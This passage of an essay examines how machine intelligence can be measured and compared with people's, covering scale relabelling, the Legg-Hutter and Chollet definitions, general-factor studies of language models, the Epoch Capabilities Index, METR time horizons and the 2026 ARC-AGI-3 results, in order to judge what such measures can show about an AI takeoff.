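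Relabelling a scale without changing its order does not change the date on which a system reaches a given level. If a person scores 32 on the original scale, she scores 5 on the logarithmic one, and the system overtakes her in year five on both. The time between two dates does not change either, so an observer who knows only the order of the levels can still measure speed as the time a machine took to get from one level to another.

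Identifying a discontinuity takes more than an ordering. Numbers can be assigned to the same ordering so that any rising series climbs steadily, or so that a steady climb contains a sudden jump. A literal break in the curve would survive a smooth change of scale, but its size could change, and size is what separates a discontinuity from an ordinary good year. Anyone who predicts or denies a jump in intelligence therefore needs a reason to prefer one set of numbers over the others. So does anyone who describes a machine as "far above people", because that is a claim about the size of a gap.

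Even if we measure the jump in years, its size still depends on how the scores are numbered. A forecaster who saw the scores doubling would have expected 64 in year seven, so the system got there two years early. It is still two years early if we relabel the scores and the forecast together. But the forecaster chose doubling because it looked like the simplest pattern, and which pattern looks simplest depends on the numbers used. Another forecaster might have expected the latest gain of four points a year to continue, which puts 64 in year eighteen and makes the system thirteen years early.

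Arguments that AI progress must fizzle out have the same weakness. Yudkowsky reports that each doubling of a fixed chess program's computing power lets it look ahead by the same number of extra moves, which seems to add the same number of Elo points. This looks like sharply diminishing returns. But by the usual formula, 400 extra Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so each doubling also multiplies those odds by a fixed factor. Measured in odds, the returns no longer look logarithmic. Both measures are valid, and whether the returns are poor depends on what somebody wants the chess program for.

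The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives a more extreme example in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He imagines a world that consists only of chess, where a perfect player has an intelligence of 1. Programs improve steadily toward 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t. Relabeling each intelligence I as 1/(1 − I) gives a program at 0.5 a score of 2, one at 0.9 a score of 10, and one at 0.99 a score of 100. As t approaches 1, the new score goes to infinity, so the graph shows a singularity even though the programs play exactly as before.

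Hutter doubts that a real explosion would accompany this one. He finds the original scale more plausible because a chess program at t + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t, but he offers little support beyond that intuition. He also gives a reason to distrust it. A fraction of a second often decides a race, and the winner may take everything. Among very strong competitors, a tiny lead on the original scale could likewise decide who has power, and a curve that looked flat would then hide the changes that people cared about most.

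Relabelling a scale can make the same history look gradual or explosive without changing how dangerous a machine is. The shape of a curve is therefore evidence about the world only if the units mean something apart from the curve, as chess odds, dollars and hours do.

### A formula for every mind

Somebody chose the three skills on the list. Several theorists have tried to do without a list by defining intelligence for all possible minds and tasks. The best known of these definitions, which Hoel discussed, is from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

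Legg and Hutter describe every task as an exchange in which an agent acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it does best by always guessing one, which is right half the time, while none and two are each right a quarter of the time. A better agent would also keep track of the results, in case the coins are biased. They think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this form.

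They then define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, treated as a rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into its next action |
| μ | An environment, treated as a rule that gives the chances of each observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
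| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score, a number between 0 and 1 |

This is a weighted sum, like the averages in the table of three skills, but with infinitely many environments as the tests. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments.

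The weights fall quickly as complexity rises. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. An agent that improves its reward by 0.01 in the 10-bit environment therefore adds about ten thousand times as much to its score as one that goes from failure to perfection in the 30-bit environment. *Universal Intelligence* ranks the chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that remembers which actions have brought reward, because chess is a complicated environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the simple ones. That makes sense if the aim is to reward generality. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while those at or below 100 decide almost the whole score. It proposes ways to rank agents without giving them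 numbers, which would show which agent is ahead but not by how much.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor is part of being intelligent, and they weight environments so that agents who use it do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. If the objection is right, their formula for intelligence has included a disputable choice from the start.

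The formula also involves a choice about how to weigh early rewards against later ones. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends eighty rounds exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After a hundred rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36. After a thousand the second is ahead, by 936 to 900. Which one is better depends on how much early rewards matter. Legg and Hutter didn't want to set a discount rate by hand, so they allowed only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. As they acknowledge, the weighting of early and late rewards is then built into each environment instead.

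The measure is of little use for dating a takeoff. No computer program can work out K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. Nobody knows how people would score either, so the measure can't show when machines pass them. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialized for handling human senses, and wonder whether people would do much better than some existing learning programs.

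The measure also has a maximum score, which belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible environment and future and that no real computer could run. Hutter (2012) doesn't conclude that this limit rules out an intelligence explosion, though he remarks that it does if taken at face value. One of his reasons is that people may be far below the limit. He doubts that they are already close to it but can't exclude it.

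### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Theorists call this computer the reference machine, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language. A task that takes ten characters in one language may take fifty in another that lacks the right built-in command.

For many purposes the choice of machine doesn't matter. A translator program can convert any program for one machine into a program for the other, so switching machines never lengthens the shortest program by more than the length of the translator. Legg and Hutter rely on this when they call complexity nearly independent of the machine. But the weights in their measure halve with each added bit of complexity, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. They acknowledged that switching machines can change which of two agents ranks higher,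 but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that it can be as large as anyone likes. Their simplest construction works roughly as follows.

1. Take AIXI, which has the highest possible score on some reference machine, and note the first action it chooses.
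2. Design an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever.
3. Choose new weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total and leave 0.1% for everything else.

AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. AIXI behaves exactly as it did before, but it has gone from being ranked the most intelligent agent possible to being ranked among the least intelligent.

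A related construction can favor any agent that a programmer could write. The environment behaves normally as long as an agent does what the favored agent would do, and gives no further reward once it does anything else. With enough weight on this environment, the favored agent gets almost the top score. Leike and Hutter point out that the favored agent could even be one that does nothing. They conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective". Hutter, who also helped define the score, was still calling it objective in 2012.

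These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The proof leaves open whether people would rank below an agent that does nothing if the reference machine were a sensible one. The formula can't rule this out until someone specifies which machines are sensible, and nobody has done so satisfactorily. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify the simplest machines by calculating how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation doesn't converge.

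Another idea is to admit only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule might still admit contrived machines, because both translators can be short. A machine rigged to bring its favored agent within about a thousandth of the top score needs only around ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the favored agent, but an agent that does nothing takes very little space.

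Leike and Hutter also show that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. To dominate another agent, an agent would have to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two would then have to act differently at some point. But some possible environment leads both agents to that point and from then on gives the maximum reward to the seemingly worse agent and nothing to the other, so the seemingly better agent isn't at least as good everywhere.

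Y could therefore dominate the person only because the list of tests left out some environments. As with the "no free lunch" theorem, this matters little in practice, because the environments that would prevent dominance are nothing like our world. But a claim of dominance always depends on a judgment about which environments to include. That judgment is usually much easier than setting exact weights, because people who disagree about how much programming matters can still agree to ignore environments that punish a particular first move.

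### Steering the future

Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he builds the phrase up in three steps.

- Optimization is steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue steered chess games toward positions in which it had won, although Garry Kasparov was trying to steer them elsewhere.
- "Cross-domain" means that the ability works for many kinds of problem. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.
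- "Efficient" separates engineers from natural selection, which also produces excellent designs in many domains but takes far more time and computation.

Within one domain, this approach deals with the problem of relabelling. Suppose there are a million possible circuit designs and only ten are at least as good as the one a system found. That design is in the top hundred-thousandth of the possibilities. Scoring the circuits differently won't change that fraction, as long as their order stays the same. Counting therefore turns a ranking into a quantity, but only if there is an agreed way to count the possibilities, which is easier for circuits than for friendships or scientific theories.

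Comparing systems across domains again requires choosing weights. One system may hit very narrow targets in a few domains while another hits broader targets in many, and a third may do moderately well with very little computation. Yudkowsky gives no rule for weighing narrowness, breadth and efficiency against one another. His definition explains why a human engineer ranks above a beaver, which is behind on breadth and not ahead on much else, but it does not make X and the person comparable.

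He doesn't claim it does more. He devised the definition for other work and warns that it "might not be apt for reasoning about the intelligence explosion". The narrowness of a target doesn't correspond directly to most things historians or economists can observe, so he thinks it may be wiser to reason about kinds of growth that correspond directly to what they observe. To pose the question, he suggests pointing to the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that lets people play chess, price bonds and invent guns. Early scientists who wondered why fire is hot could point to a fire. If they had defined fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, they would have put their answer into the question.

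Yudkowsky also warns against settling the matter by definition. One researcher defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity K of an isolated program, which can grow only as the logarithm of time. By that definition, self-improvement would be extremely slow. But a program could presumably design better computer chips without increasing its own K, and the chips would work whether or not this counted as self-improvement. Believers in a takeoff likewise can't make one more likely by defining intelligence as something that grows exponentially.

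### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible, published his own definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). He objected that researchers had been measuring skill, which is only what intelligence produces. Developers can create skill at a known task by building in the answer, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited practice. With enough recorded play, even a table that looks up the most similar stored situation could master a video game, but neither method helps with a new game.

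Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, called the scope. Leaving out some detail about the different ways training can go, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Skill is the level the system reaches on the task. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the relevant information it takes in during training, excluding repetition and noise. Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that performs perfectly in training needs many changes to pass the final test. Chollet defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so in practice researchers can only approximate them.

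Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level, and each starts with a tenth of the solution built in. One needs experience worth another tenth, and the other needs experience worth seven tenths. Credit is divided by the sum of what is built in and what is learned from experience, which is 0.2 for the first system and 0.8 for the second. The first therefore gets four times the credit, if everything else is equal.

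The remaining term, value, is the weight given to each task. Chollet calls it subjective, and he says the same about preferring one scope to another. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all minds on a single absolute scale and argues for measuring machines on tasks relevant to humans, because those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. His formula still requires a choice of weights, and anyone who uses it has to state them explicitly.

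Chollet's measure still allows for machines that are more intelligent than people. He sees no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper limit, and he says that systems that generalize better, or have a broader scope, would be more intelligent than us. "Smarter than humans" is therefore meaningful on his account once someone has fixed the tasks and their values.

Chollet sets strict conditions for a fair comparison of two systems' intelligence. They must be able to learn the same tasks, they should start with similar built-in knowledge, and they must be compared at a level of skill both can reach. The more intelligent system is the one that reaches that level with less experience on average. Comparing the highest skill each can achieve doesn't compare their intelligence.

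This makes the measure awkward for studying takeoffs. A machine that needed a thousand lifetimes of training data but then outperformed people at every job would transform the world, yet Chollet's formula could still rank it below a teenager. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a system can beat educated adults at tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still score near the bottom on the unfamiliar puzzles in tests based on his definition. It adds that such tests may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

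Legg and Hutter had already objected to including computing resources in a definition of intelligence. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. The objection only partly applies to Chollet, whose main formula counts information instead of brain size, and Legg and Hutter's own measure also rewards agents that learn quickly from data. But the example shows that equally capable agents can differ in efficiency. For a takeoff, achievement probably matters first, because it determines what a machine can do to the world. Efficiency matters indirectly, because a machine that learns from little data can move into new fields sooner.

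Chollet's idea became ARC, a series of tests made of puzzles that people can solve without special training. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles are small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its designers list several resources that a player might save, including data, time, computing power and risk. They make what they call an "opinionated decision" to reduce all of these to one number, the count of moves.

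The scoring involves further decisions. On each level, scorers divide a human baseline by the AI's number of moves and square the result (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026), so an AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels also carry more weight, according to *Schema* (2026).

Squaring the ratios can't change which of two systems did better on a single level, but it can change which has the higher average across levels. Suppose one system takes twice as many moves as people do on each of two levels, which gives it a ratio of 0.5 on both. Another nearly matches people on the first level, with a ratio of 0.9, but fails the second and scores 0. If the levels count equally, the first system wins by 0.5 to 0.45 without squaring, while the second wins by about 0.41 to 0.25 with it.

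Squaring also affects how progress looks over time. Suppose the best system needs eight times as many moves as people do on every level, and that the number of moves it needs halves each year. Its yearly scores would be 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%. A reader who saw only the scores would think that progress had exploded just as machines reached the human level, although the systems had improved by the same factor every year.

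## What test results show about a general factor

Every composite score described so far depends on weights that somebody chose. But if every system that was better at programming were also better at planning and persuasion, any sensible weights would give the same ranking, and people could reasonably talk about one scale. Psychologists have studied whether people's skills go together like this for more than a century, and AI researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

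### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that confirms this pattern across many populations and sets of tests. Psychologists summarize the pattern with a single number for each person, called the general factor, or g. It is a weighted sum of the person's test scores, with the weights chosen statistically to capture as much as possible of the differences between people.

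How much a single number can capture depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. If every pair among k tests has the same positive correlation r, the best single number accounts for this share of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, the general factor accounts for 46% of the variance in scores. In human tests it typically accounts for 40–60%, and more specific talents and chance make up the rest. A small set of tests makes the factor look stronger than it is, since even five completely unrelated tests would give a figure of 20%.

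The general factor predicts school results, job performance and health. Independently built sets of tests also produce almost the same factor, with correlations above 0.95. At least for people, this weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that equally plausible scales of intelligence would give very different results.

A general factor, g, can appear in test scores even if the brain contains no one thing that g measures. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor will appear whenever tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. A vocabulary test and an arithmetic test might both use memory, attention and reading, and they would then correlate even if no single ability governed both. Psychologists still disagree about whether g causes such correlations or only summarizes them. This matters for a takeoff because an engineer could increase g directly only if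 it is a cause.

A general factor describes only how test-takers differ. Nearly every adult can recognize a friend's face, so that ability contributes almost nothing to the factor, however much of the brain it uses. Similarly, if every AI model completely lacked some ability, they would all score zero on a test of it, and the test would not affect the factor.

### One factor across AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by analyzing models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, as they would analyze people's test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, did this for 591 models and 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% they give for people. They suspected that their benchmarks were too similar, which would inflate the figure. They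 preferred to call the factor achievement rather than general intelligence, because they expected real general intelligence to show up in tests of spatial ability as well as verbal ones.

Other early studies found more than one factor. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, which it named reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also reduced benchmark scores to a few components, and related these to the computing power used to train the models.

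Newer studies mostly report one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his core tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed a wider range of benchmarks, all created in 2023 or later.

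| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | About half |

The highest figure comes from the smallest set of tests, Krakauer's five, which cover only general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The lowest comes from a set that also includes video, games and office work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* uses its own 75% to criticize many popular benchmarks for measuring the same thing.

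Pooling models from different years also inflates these figures. Studies of AI models usually cover several years of releases, and the later models are better at nearly everything. The same effect appears in a school with pupils from five to fifteen, where children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Among pupils of the same age, the link mostly disappears. When Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs, the median correlations were between 0.68 and 0.79, both for pairs from the same subject and for pairs from different subjects. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations even between tests on which current models rank differently.

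To reduce this problem, Krakauer grouped the models by period. On four benchmarks, the first factor captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next few months, and 64% among four released from September 2024 on. He suggests that models were becoming more specialized as developers trained some of them to reason at length. That may be right, but four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first factor would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

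### Whether one ability lies behind the factor

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce these results, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work to improve each one because customers want models that can do many things.

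AI systems have shown both narrow and broad ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet they outperformed specialized programs at many language tasks.

To distinguish between the two possibilities, Epoch AI removed the first factor from the scores and examined what remained. One more component barely exceeded what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and at long practical tasks, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five all came from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness".

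Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks, and the gains apparently did not make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent world. It finds stronger evidence in the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, because they would need less of that data if progress in one field carried over to the rest. But developers might buy such data even in a deep world, if training on one industry's tasks also made models better at others.

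The two worlds make different kinds of takeoff likely. In a deep world, a single discovery could raise every skill together, as a jump in general intelligence would require. In a contingent world, a discovery would raise some skills, but the others would need separate work. Progress could still be fast and broad, because a developer with enough money can work on everything at once. Epoch AI expects that capabilities would then keep improving quite generally as long as the investment continued. We therefore can't infer from a strong general factor whether developers have found one way to improve every skill or are improving many skills separately.

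### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Benchmarks quickly become outdated. Today's models all get nearly full marks on tests that were hard for the models of 2020, so those tests can't distinguish between them. The models of 2020 would all have scored zero on the tests that can. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a method for joining many benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI uses this method, which has four steps, for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

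1. Collect the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.
2. Assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), which traces an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most questions to passing most of them.
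3. Have a computer find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together come closest to the known scores.
4. Fix the units. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

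On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 23% and GPT-5 88%. The scale can include even models that never took the same test. If an old model took tests A and B and a new one took B and C, other models' results on all three show how much harder C is than A.

The formula fits well for something so simple. On benchmarks with more than 40 known scores, it explains 81% of the variation on average. But the results still depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. For example, splitting one benchmark into two equally hard halves makes its questions count twice. The original collection probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and a highly specialized model can score low on the index despite excelling in its own field. The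 current version combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and a different set of 41 would give somewhat different results.

Like Elo ratings in chess, the index has no maximum or true zero, but a gap of a certain size has a definite meaning. On any one benchmark, a given gap always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor. This depends on the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues assumed because it was simple and roughly matched how scores usually rise.

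### What the index shows about a jump

The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by about 41 points since early 2023. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, so values differ slightly between editions.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
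| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place in late October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data, compared with 6 for models without such training.

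The trend changed slope without a sudden jump. The steepest rise between neighboring rows of the table was from o1-mini to o1, when the index gained 6 points in three months, or about five months of progress at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose at about 16 points a year, close to the recent trend.

Even the bend is uncertain. Ho and colleagues wrote a program to detect changes of pace and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold, which was a doubling. They also tested the program on artificial data. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it detected a real doubling within two or three months, but when the pace did not change, it still reported a change 38% of the time on average. A separate measure, described below, also sped up in 2024, which makes a false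 alarm less likely.

The curve's shape also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues found that a steady rise on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can do. An average year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies that length by about 7.6. The same progress therefore looks like a straight line on their scale and an exponential curve when measured by task length. *General capability* raises this difficulty for any claim that AI is accelerating.

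The index is least reliable at the top, where a takeoff would appear. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, and a model two units above scores 99.8%. The second unit represents almost two years of progress at the recent average, yet a few faulty questions could hide it. Once models score nearly full marks on the hardest benchmarks, an enormous gain and a modest one will look alike until somebody writes harder tests. The method also overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because nearly every model scores close to zero on them at first.

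The index can show that the pace of published progress changed, and roughly when. It can also count against a claim that a particular release was a huge leap on the skills the index's benchmarks cover. It can't rule out a jump in a skill that no benchmark measures, or in an unreleased model.

### Why people need not fit on the same line

Even if one number summarized all AI models perfectly, it might not summarize people. Suppose a researcher uses a school's pupils to work out how reading ability rises with shoe size, and then measures a man with large feet who never learned to read. His shoe size would put him at the top of the scale, although he can't read. The pattern was real among the pupils, but it arose because they learned to read as their feet grew, and he didn't.

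A model's abilities likewise reflect how developers build models, while a person's reflect evolution and upbringing. Under the index's formula, higher capability gives a higher expected score on every benchmark. If a person beats a model at puzzle games but loses to it at advanced chemistry, no single number for her can fit both results, because it would have to be higher than the model's for the games and lower for the chemistry. Models also beat one another on different tests, but usually by small enough margins that one number per model still predicts most of their scores.

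A high rank on the index therefore doesn't show that a model can replace a person. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two newer models that led the index by then.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores correlate. The abilities include reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Each is worth 10% of a total score, and 100% means AGI.

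GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, but their scores on individual abilities are more informative than the totals. Both models did far better at general knowledge than at storing new memories. These abilities are hard to separate in people, who acquire knowledge by remembering it. A language model acquires most of its knowledge during training, and afterwards it may retain nothing from one conversation to the next. Abilities that occur together in people can therefore occur separately in a machine, for a reason unrelated to how intelligent either is.

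This score handles the weights better than most composites do. Each ability counts for at most 10%, so a model can't make up for a weakness by being superhuman elsewhere. A model that scores 100% matches the educated adult on all ten abilities, whatever the weights. Below 100%, the weights matter a great deal, and two models that score 60% could have very different strengths. Because of the maximum, the score also can't measure how far a machine has surpassed people, so it could mark the start of a takeoff but not the end.

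Adapting the human tests to machines still involves choices, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that these need their own defense, however well psychologists have tested the theory on people. It adds that the definition leaves out acting independently and doesn't make clear whether doing a task only when prompted is enough to meet it.

### Human working time as a unit

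METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people, instead of ranking people and machines together. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours. They have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50%.

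On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that the model's odds of success fell by about a third each time task length doubled. Extending the same curve to 95% success gives a horizon of around two minutes. The "five-hour horizon" is therefore an average over a very uneven record, in which Claude Opus 4.5 could do many tasks that take an expert a working day and still fail at some that take a few minutes.

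METR (2026) later enlarged the set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, but a correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth. In the January table, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the best models are nearing the limit of this measure too.

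Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are meaningful units on their own, so a discontinuity would be easy to describe. If horizons double every four months, a release that raised them from 5 hours to 500 would amount to more than two years of progress at once. METR's data could in principle show such a jump without any scale of general intelligence, though only for tasks like the ones METR uses.

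The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people who have the skills for them, so no particular number of hours marks the point where machines equal people. A claim about how fast machines improve can use "a longer time horizon" in place of "more intelligent", but a longer horizon doesn't show whether a model is better than people at skills that nobody timed.

### A jump on one test

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions, changed much more sharply in 2026. Chollet (2026) reported at its launch in March that people could solve every game and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Of two later models, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

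GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two changes.

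The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so 62.7% is the better figure for measuring progress between models. The higher figure may be fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing the games doesn't lose her train of thought after each move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports outside criticism that the record scores owe much to such tuning. The size of the effect supports the critics' point that a benchmark score measures a model and its software together.

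ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who finished it. With OpenAI's features on and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. On this one kind of task, machines went from far below ordinary people to above them within about six months.

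Part of that speed probably comes from the test. Models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people, whereas ARC Prize had expected them to need many more moves than people even on games they could solve. On a test like this, a model that slowly gets better at working out rules can score near zero for a long time and then climb very quickly once it understands most of the games.

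ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change", but the model's score on the Epoch index is close to the recent trend. The two results are compatible because the index averages over dozens of benchmarks, while ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of problem. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which most other work lacks.

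## Whether the human range is narrow

AI passed ordinary people at ARC-AGI-3's games within about six months. An older argument for a hard takeoff leads to a more dramatic prediction, that once AI matches the least able person, it will pass the most able one almost at once. Bostrom's slogan for this was "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." The prediction is based on the claim that all people sit in a small part of the range of possible intelligence.

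### The village idiot and Einstein

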